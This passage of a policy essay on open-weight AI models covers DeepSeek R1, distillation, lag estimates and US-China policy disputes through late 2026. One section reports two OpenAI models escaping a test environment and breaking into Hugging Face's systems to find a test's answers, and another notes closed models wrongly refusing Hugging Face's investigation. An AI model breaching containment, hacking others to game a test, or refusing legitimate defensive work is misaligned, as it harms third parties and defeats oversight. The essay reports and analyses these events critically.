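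DeepSeek's R1 shows the difference. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by reward), but gave few details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model of similar ability, and a report on its training.

DeepSeek had started from its existing language model, V3. It trained the model on mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, rewarding correct answers and reasoning laid out in the required format. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also described two failed approaches that were more complicated. In one it graded each step of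 the reasoning, and in the other it searched through possible continuations, as a chess program does.

A competitor who had only R1's weights would have had an excellent model and could have read its reasoning, but wouldn't have known that such simple rewards were enough. The report was also useful without R1's weights. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, and colleagues used the method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30. They started from weights published by Alibaba, which saved them the cost of training a model from scratch.

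DeepSeek's report probably helped developers who were behind more than it helped the leaders. OpenAI already had a method that worked, and Google had shown an experimental reasoning model the month before. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar recipe the same week and kept its weights private, so other developers would have had much of the idea within days even if DeepSeek had withheld its report. But universities and smaller companies learned a great deal from the report that the leaders had kept to themselves.

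Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered it unclear whether well-documented open models help research more than weights alone. R1 suggests that documentation matters a lot when the method is new. Someone who wants to slow other developers therefore has at least as much reason to worry about the paper as about the weights.

### Copying, money and safety research

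Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind catch up. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Llama and Alibaba models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions generated while it was training R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on the olympiad exam, while the same starting model scored only 47 per cent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. Copying a strong model thus worked much better than repeating the process that made it strong. The leading developers gain less from distillation, because a copy rarely surpasses the original and they already have better models to copy.

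Released weights make distillation easier, because no company can close the copying developer's account or hide the model's reasoning, but distillation is possible without them. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that Moonshot's K3 was "somewhat distilled", but this is one commentator's opinion and doesn't show how much time the copying saved. How governments should respond to distillation is a separate dispute, mostly about China.

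Releases could raise or lower investment in AI. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, apparently because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected. Less than two weeks later, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion that year, largely on data centres. Neither event shows what investment would have been without R1. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought such indirect effects were small and wasn't sure whether they were good or bad on balance. More investment might bring general AI sooner, but having more products before then might make its arrival less sudden.

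Releasing a model's weights can also push leading developers to move faster. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman called R1 an invigorating competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's model changed a leading developer's timetable. But Altman was describing when OpenAI would release models, not when it could build them. DeepSeek also offered R1 in a popular free app, which might have put the same pressure on OpenAI even if the weights had stayed private.

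Released weights can also slow AI development by lowering profits. CSET pointed out that customers may use open models instead of paying for closed ones, leaving the leading developers with less money and less reason to invest in expensive research. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one online marketplace that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete. The price difference can be large. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2.

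If this competition were leaving leading companies short of money for frontier research, we should see it in their revenue. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Open models may have reduced that figure, but Anthropic still had a great deal of money for research.

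Released weights also help safety research, and EleutherAI had expected this benefit to outweigh any time lost. One reason, given by a participant in the 2024 discussion, is that people who want better models mostly need to know how to train them, while people who want safe ones often need to examine a finished model. AISI, the British institute, agrees that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights. The gain could exceed the loss. If there were two years left to make AI safe, and a release shortened them by a month but made safety research 10 per cent more productive, researchers would do about 25 months' worth of work in 23 months. Nobody knows whether the real figures are anything like these, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

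### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding how long ago a closed model was as good as the best open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. By this standard, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

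Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and compared open-weight models with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR data to compare how long a task open and closed models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered cyber skills. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested broader abilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI test.

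| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
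| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best open model each day, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |

Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months, but the real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a public set of programming problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. An analysis of 17 tests in 2026 also found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models, so outsiders can't compare open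 models with the most advanced ones.

It is also hard to say whether the gap is closing. On cyber skills, it had narrowed by July from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's overall figure rose slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Llama 3.1 only 71. The figure also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because 29 days had passed.

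The gap between the best closed and the best open models doesn't measure frontier speed-up, since it stays the same if both arrive equally early. It would also shrink if the leaders ran into technical trouble, even if nobody had sped up. A shrinking gap shows catch-up, but not that open releases caused it. Moonshot and Z.ai may have gained from other companies' weights, but also from published papers, distillation of closed models, or their own research.

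### Illustration: a method that saves 20 per cent

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold fall each year. Suppose it still holds, and a developer publishes a method that cuts the computing needed by 20 per cent. Everyone who adopts it can do 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much with the same computers. Ordinary progress would have produced the same gain after t months, where

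3^(t/12) = 1.25, so t = 12 × ln 1.25 / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 months.

The method therefore brings a given ability forward by at most about 2.4 months, and by less if the leading developers also buy more computing power every year. If their computing power grows fourfold annually, the combined growth is twelvefold and the method saves about 1.1 months. It saves the leaders no time if they already use it, and at most a few weeks if somebody else would have published it a few weeks later.

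Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. With a fixed amount of computing power, that range makes the 20 per cent saving worth between 1.6 and 4.5 months. Their estimate also describes the years up to 2023, and if efficiency now improves faster, the same saving is worth less time.

Small savings can still add up. Ten independent methods that each save 20 per cent would together cut the computing needed by almost nine-tenths, about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. A developer's general policy on publishing methods may therefore matter much more than any single paper. But one can't simply add those two years to the trend, because it already includes many published methods.

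### Illustration: what a six-month lag means

How much less an open model can do than the best public model depends on how fast models are improving, as well as on the lag in months. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If an open model is six months behind on the same curve, the best public model can manage tasks 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long. When the best public model can manage 27-hour tasks, the open one would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

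Mozilla did a similar calculation with a slower doubling time of 5.5 months and a lag of 4.4 months, which gives a ratio of only 1.74. With METR's later doubling time, the same lag would give 2.3. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in what they can do. Mowshowitz noticed this with Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". However, the ratio compares only the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete, so a model with a third of the time horizon isn't a third as useful to a company or as dangerous in a criminal's hands.

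### What nobody has measured

The acceleration reason depends on how fast the frontier would have moved without a particular release, and nobody has measured that. Llama came out while developers were also buying more chips, hiring more people and reading each other's papers, and researchers can't observe how 2023 would have gone without it. CSET called for research on how far open models promote AI development, and in 2026 Özcan and colleagues found still few specific studies even of their economic effects.

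Much larger changes could also hide the effect of a release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR estimated the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. If a release had brought Anthropic's next model forward by three weeks, figures that uncertain could not have shown it.

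The leading developers could provide better evidence. They know which outside methods they adopted and when, and whether their staff were already working on something similar. An independent evaluator could ask a developer's researchers how long they would have needed without a given paper or set of weights, and check their answers against dated internal records. Such estimates would still be rough, and the developer might not let the evaluator publish them, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show.

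So far, the case that open releases help other developers catch up is much stronger than the case that they advance the frontier. Pan's $30 experiment and DeepSeek's distilled models are direct evidence that they help others catch up, while the case that they advance the frontier rests on plausible mechanisms, a few outside improvements such as YaRN, and Altman's promise to release some models sooner. The 2024 questioner was probably right that the weights of a conventional model like Llama did little to advance the frontier directly, but had less reason to conclude that they saved nobody any time.

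## What does the argument over China and open weights mix together?

The evidence that open releases help trailing developers catch up matters most to people who care which developers are trailing. In Washington, that concern is usually about China. A politician who warns that open weights help China may mean that its military will use American weights, or that its developers will learn from them and build better models. Since 2025 politicians have also complained that weights published by Chinese companies may be unsafe for the Americans who use them, or useful to criminals anywhere. Another complaint is that Chinese developers may be distilling closed American models.

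| Claim | Channel | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| China's military may use American weights | Misuse, with a government as the user | Withhold weights that would add to what its army can already do |
| American weights may help Chinese developers catch up | Catch-up | Withhold the weights and the methods behind them, and limit access to chips |
| Chinese weights may be unsafe for American users | Neither, since the user means no harm | Test the models, and restrict them where a fault would do most damage |
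| Chinese weights may help criminals | Misuse | Test models before release, in China too, and improve defences |
| Chinese developers may gain by distilling closed American models | Catch-up | Detect and close the accounts, and penalise the companies |

A remedy for one of these problems can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Keeping Llama private wouldn't stop anyone from distilling Claude, which is already closed. If American companies published better open models to draw customers away from Chinese ones, Chinese developers would have more American weights to learn from.

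CSET distinguished several of these claims before DeepSeek became famous. It separated the risk that adversaries would use open models from the risks that the models would help adversaries' research and that criminals would use them maliciously. It also thought armies and intelligence services might find open models too unreliable for sensitive work.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the work to wide attention that November. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and they hoped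 to try it later on strategic planning and command.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't say how they measured this or whether anyone was using ChatBIT. In another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. A third paper described using Llama to process police data.

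One of Meta's answers, given to Reuters, was that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised because its terms forbade military applications. This addresses neither reason for withholding weights, since Meta could do little to enforce its terms on an army that had downloaded the model.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of words and word fragments used in ordinary training. Her objection is about misuse, because she was questioning whether the tool worked. But fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch.

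Meta also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant when China was already spending heavily to overtake the United States in AI. This is a fairly good answer to the concern that open weights help China catch up. A country that can pay to train its own large models saves little by getting an old one free, and nobody learns how to build a better model by fine-tuning a small chatbot on military conversations.

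Meta's point about China's spending answers the concern about misuse only if that spending had already given China's military something as good as Llama. That was plausible, since CSET had named DeepSeek among foreign developers with capable open models, but Meta would have had to argue for it. An army can benefit from a free tool however much its government spends elsewhere. Meta's description "outdated" applies only to the model in the paper. By November 2024 Meta had also published Llama 3.1, which was close to the frontier and just as easy for the Academy to download.

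ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that researchers linked to the Chinese military wanted to use American weights, weak evidence that the weights helped them much, and almost no evidence about whether China will catch up in AI. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists collaborate so much. That collaboration is a reason to expect China to catch up whatever Meta does with its weights, but it has less to do with whether an army can use a particular model.

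In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use its models for military work, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Meta could consistently want the American military to have Llama and the Chinese military not to have it, but it is harder to argue that open models matter to American defence and are irrelevant to China's.

### DeepSeek turns the argument round

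CSET wrote its analysis when most of the open-model ecosystem was in the United States and allied countries, and the question was whether Americans should share what they had. In January 2025, a Chinese company released R1, one of the best reasoning models in the world, as a free download.

China now had a strong open model of its own, which weakened both complaints about American weights. It also gave Zuckerberg a better argument for keeping American models open than the one about Chinese espionage. Politicians who had worried that China would get American models began to worry that Americans would come to depend on Chinese ones.

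R1 also raised doubts about export controls, the rules that limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because scarcity had led its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the opposite view the same month.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's base model, V3, came out about a year after comparable American models were developed, and he judged it weaker than them by about as much as if their training budgets had been halved. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train (a quarter times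 a half). Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3, so the actual saving was roughly eightfold at most.

He also did not think that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's inventions, since it reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as the leading American companies. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands of chips, but he expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions, and that this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China got that many chips, he feared it would devote more of its AI to military purposes and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would have such systems to themselves for a while, and might use them to build better ones.

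This is a catch-up argument, but the danger here is military domination, whereas Bostrom feared that rivals in a close race would neglect safety. Amodei also expected American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's efficiency ideas quickly and spend the savings on more capable models. Someone worried about speeding up frontier AI would see that as a drawback of DeepSeek's openness, while Amodei treated it as normal business.

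He did not discuss the public release of R1's weights. The release hardly mattered to his argument, because access to chips would limit what China could train next whether or not DeepSeek gave its models away.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Amodei took no position in that essay on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

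Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces worked examples for training. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting training data from Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

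Of the three campaigns, MiniMax's accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total.

Anthropic gave two reasons for concern about distillation and moved between them rather freely. The first is catch-up, because distillation lets foreign companies close the gap that export controls are supposed to preserve. The second is misuse, because distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards and so could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic warned that this risk "multiplies" if these companies publish the weights. The misuse concern is reasonable, but a Chinese company that trained an equally capable model entirely by itself could also leave out the safeguards. Stopping distillation therefore reduces misuse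 only by making dangerous models arrive later or turn out weaker.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much the copying helped. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, partly by matching them to the public profiles of Moonshot staff, but it holds the records and competes with the companies it accused. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told PBS that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like looking for "needles in an enormous haystack".

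Better evidence came when American companies improved their defences. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which had been one way to draw out Claude's reasoning. The next month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because such safeguards were working. If so, distillation had been saving Z.ai time. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and that same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it said could match models three or four times its size.

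### Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 27 July it published the weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot also released a detailed technical report and three pieces of software for training large models, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Few people own computers that can run a model this large, but any developer, including Moonshot's American rivals, can read the report.

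Before the weights were released, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the American government were again trying to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. It had also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains. Other officials had discussed a public warning from the National Security Agency, and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

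Officials gave different kinds of reasons that July. One was cybersecurity. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, gave another reason. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and of using servers in Thailand with chips that American companies may not sell to China.

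Kratsios's charges are about how Moonshot made K3, and would be just as serious if it had kept the weights private. The White House partly recognised this. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open weights and ordinary distillation while calling covert, industrial-scale distillation theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for that offence. Blacklisting could deter copying, but it would do very little to protect against criminals, because they could still download the model.

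The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had meanwhile tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most cyber-capable American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

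These results suggest that K3 gave criminals some capability beyond that of the models they could already download, and that closed models were far stronger. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which paying customers would still face, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal using the available versions would therefore find a smaller difference than the scores suggest.

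Open weights also helped a defender that month. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response. It also argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using Chinese models. Chinese experts quoted by Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, attributed the proposals to American fears of losing technological dominance. That may describe some officials' motives, but it doesn't address the accusations about Claude and chips.

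### What Washington did

By early December 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese open weights. The voluntary testing scheme it agreed with American developers in August did not cover open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

The US government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation by mid-October either, according to Zhou. Reuters reported (Malay Mail, 2026) that an official committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but that the government had held back publication. American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get banned chips through shell companies. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the government had added no companies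 to the list between October 2025 and late June 2026, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence about the strength of the case against it.

The strongest measure was a rule on chips from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, which took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. That forecast concerns how fast Moonshot can catch up, and it would be the same if Moonshot stopped publishing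 weights.

Officials also sought gentler ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies that use a Chinese model, as Airbnb does for customer service, say so on their websites. This could help a customer who worries about how a Chinese model handles a complaint, but it gives no protection against a hacker.

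In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made nearly all the complaints at once. It found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, that Chinese models might behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, and that China was giving away weights to make other countries dependent on it. The committee's chairmen compared this to Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap telephone equipment small American carriers bought for years before Congress paid to remove it.

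Dependence is a different worry from misuse and catch-up. Even a harmless model built without any copying could leave its users exposed if the supplier later raised prices or stopped publishing. The committee's first recommendation was to build a competitive American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) had already reported a bill to promote American open models. Promoting these models is a sensible answer to dependence, but it is roughly the opposite of what people recommended in 2024, when the fear was that China would use American weights. Supporters of the policy should say whether they have given up that fear or think the benefit outweighs it.

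### Amodei's two threats

Many technology companies signed a letter in July supporting open weights. Anthropic didn't, and critics accused it of wanting a ban. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

His main fear was that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He didn't think it mattered whether those models had open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security service.

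His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves might have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers never intended. He thought open weights might well be riskier than closed ones on both counts, wherever they came from, because nobody can monitor or recall them. But he saw no use in forbidding American businesses to run them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

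He then made three proposals, which match the two threats as follows.

| Proposal | Authoritarian states with stronger models | Misuse and alignment problems |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China | Main remedy | Indirect help, since fewer powerful models would be trained beyond the reach of American law |
| Stop industrial-scale distillation | Supports the chip controls, because distilling takes less computing than training from scratch | No benefit claimed |
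| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | No benefit claimed | Main remedy |

Few people in this dispute have separated the reasons so clearly. Anthropic itself had been less careful in February, when it listed missing safeguards and lost American advantage as parts of one problem. Amodei was also clearly not giving the frontier speed-up reason, since he does not ask American developers to slow down anywhere in the statement. A policy of keeping China behind would only partly satisfy someone who wants more time before anybody builds very powerful AI.

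### Objections

Amodei's claim that open weights are irrelevant to the first threat holds for China's own army, which can get a Chinese company's model whether or not the company publishes it. The claim is less convincing for poorer dictatorships. Amodei says his concern isn't solely China, and a government that could never train a model like K3 can download one. To repress its own citizens, such a government needs only a model that can sort through a great many messages, not one better than America's. The Chinese paper on policing with Llama was a modest example. Moonshot's technical report may also help other Chinese developers advance, so openness could affect how soon China reaches the frontier.

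Amodei concedes that distillation cannot give China equal or superior models and can only bring it within a few months of the American frontier. So distillation alone cannot create the threat as he defines it. Cracking down on it still makes sense if a one-year lead is much safer than a three-month lead, as it would be on Bostrom's argument, but Amodei doesn't explain what the extra months are for.

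The argument against a ban on business use holds for criminal misuse but leaves out the risks to honest users. A model's alignment problems or hidden security flaws could harm a company with no criminal involved, and Amodei's own second threat includes alignment problems. If the House committee is right that ordinary tests may miss such faults, a hospital or an electricity company might reasonably avoid the models altogether. That would justify restrictions in particular settings, but hardly a general ban.

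Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered disease would threaten everyone. Supporters of open weights may also suspect that testing would in effect ban them. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, one capable of helping someone make a weapon could hardly pass a strict test. Amodei would settle the question by testing, and mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer.

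David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, made the charge of commercial interest when he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that such laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source didn't name Anthropic, so the account doesn't contradict Amodei's denial.

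Anthropic would still gain from Amodei's proposals. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects its product. A large company can also afford tests more easily than a small one, although Amodei would exempt less capable models. He acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that he insisted this had never been his goal.

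Some of Amodei's conduct supports him. He called for chip controls before DeepSeek's models were a commercial threat, and Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell in China. Disowning the ban is weaker evidence, since by then even OpenAI and Google had signed the letter and a ban would have been very unpopular in the industry. His critics have interests as well. Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights, sells the chips that people use to run them and that Amodei wants to keep out of China.

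## What did the open letters of July 2026 disagree about?

A letter in support of open weights appeared on 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models after the launch of Kimi K3. OpenAI backed the letter, and Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from it. Four days later, Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed a different letter, which OpenAI also backed, asking the US government to help create the means to slow AI development.

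### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, where many people download open models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to customers, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its test was the source.

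Nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to attack another company, so this was loss of control rather than misuse. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent such accidents, since OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, but it did make this one easier to deal with. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called the incident a live test of Amodei's argument that nobody can revoke weights after releasing them.

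Hugging Face used the incident to argue for open weights. It said the leading closed models had refused to help it investigate because their safeguards wrongly flagged its requests as an attack, so it had turned to GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared commentary describing the open model's "heroic stand". Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He wrote that OpenAI's models had already taken everything they were after and left, and that GLM-5.2 only analysed the record afterwards, without identifying the culprit. Alexander is right that the open model did not stop the attack, but Hugging Face did need a capable model to investigate it, and the leading closed ones had refused to help.

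Altman took the break-in as a reason to consider slowing AI development. He said OpenAI had paused training afterward, but didn't say whether the pause covered every model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. Buck Shlegeris, who had talked Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of GPT-2 seven years earlier, warned people worried about AI not to claim too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the incident couldn't show that such training fails. OpenAI had said only that the models lacked its usual filters against high-risk hacking.

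### The companies' case for open weights

The first letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is largely about the economy. The companies that signed it expected open weights to make AI cheaper, let small firms build on advanced models and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They wanted AI to spread into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace, but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

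One of the companies' arguments was that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. This directly addresses the misuse reason for withholding AI. The argument is strongest when closed models refuse to help defenders, as they did with Hugging Face. It is weaker when the release itself gives attackers a comparable model, and the companies assumed that attackers would have one anyway. A developer could also give known defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, but it would then decide who counts as a defender.

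They also argued that many outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This argument applies to loss of control as well as misuse, and OpenAI's slowness to notice its own models' break-in is decent evidence for it. The companies compared open models to open-source software, which they thought public scrutiny had made more secure. But a criminal with a poorly safeguarded model has no reason to replace it, whereas people who use a faulty program usually want the repaired version.

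They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. This danger is separate from misuse and acceleration, and it has to be weighed against them because it doesn't refute either reason for withholding AI. Their remedy was more competition, which they praised because it "spurs innovation", but someone who wants more time to make AI safe would see that as a drawback.

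The companies asked policymakers to distinguish distillation as an ordinary technique from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. This addressed only one part of the complaint about catch-up, whether the copying is legitimate. Bostrom's worry about a close race would remain even if a developer caught up through lawful distillation.

Finally, they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard that excludes the precedent reason. They objected to acting early mainly because they expected it to reduce competition and drive innovation overseas.

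The companies never discussed whether AI might be advancing too fast. They didn't mention China either, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

### What the employees asked for

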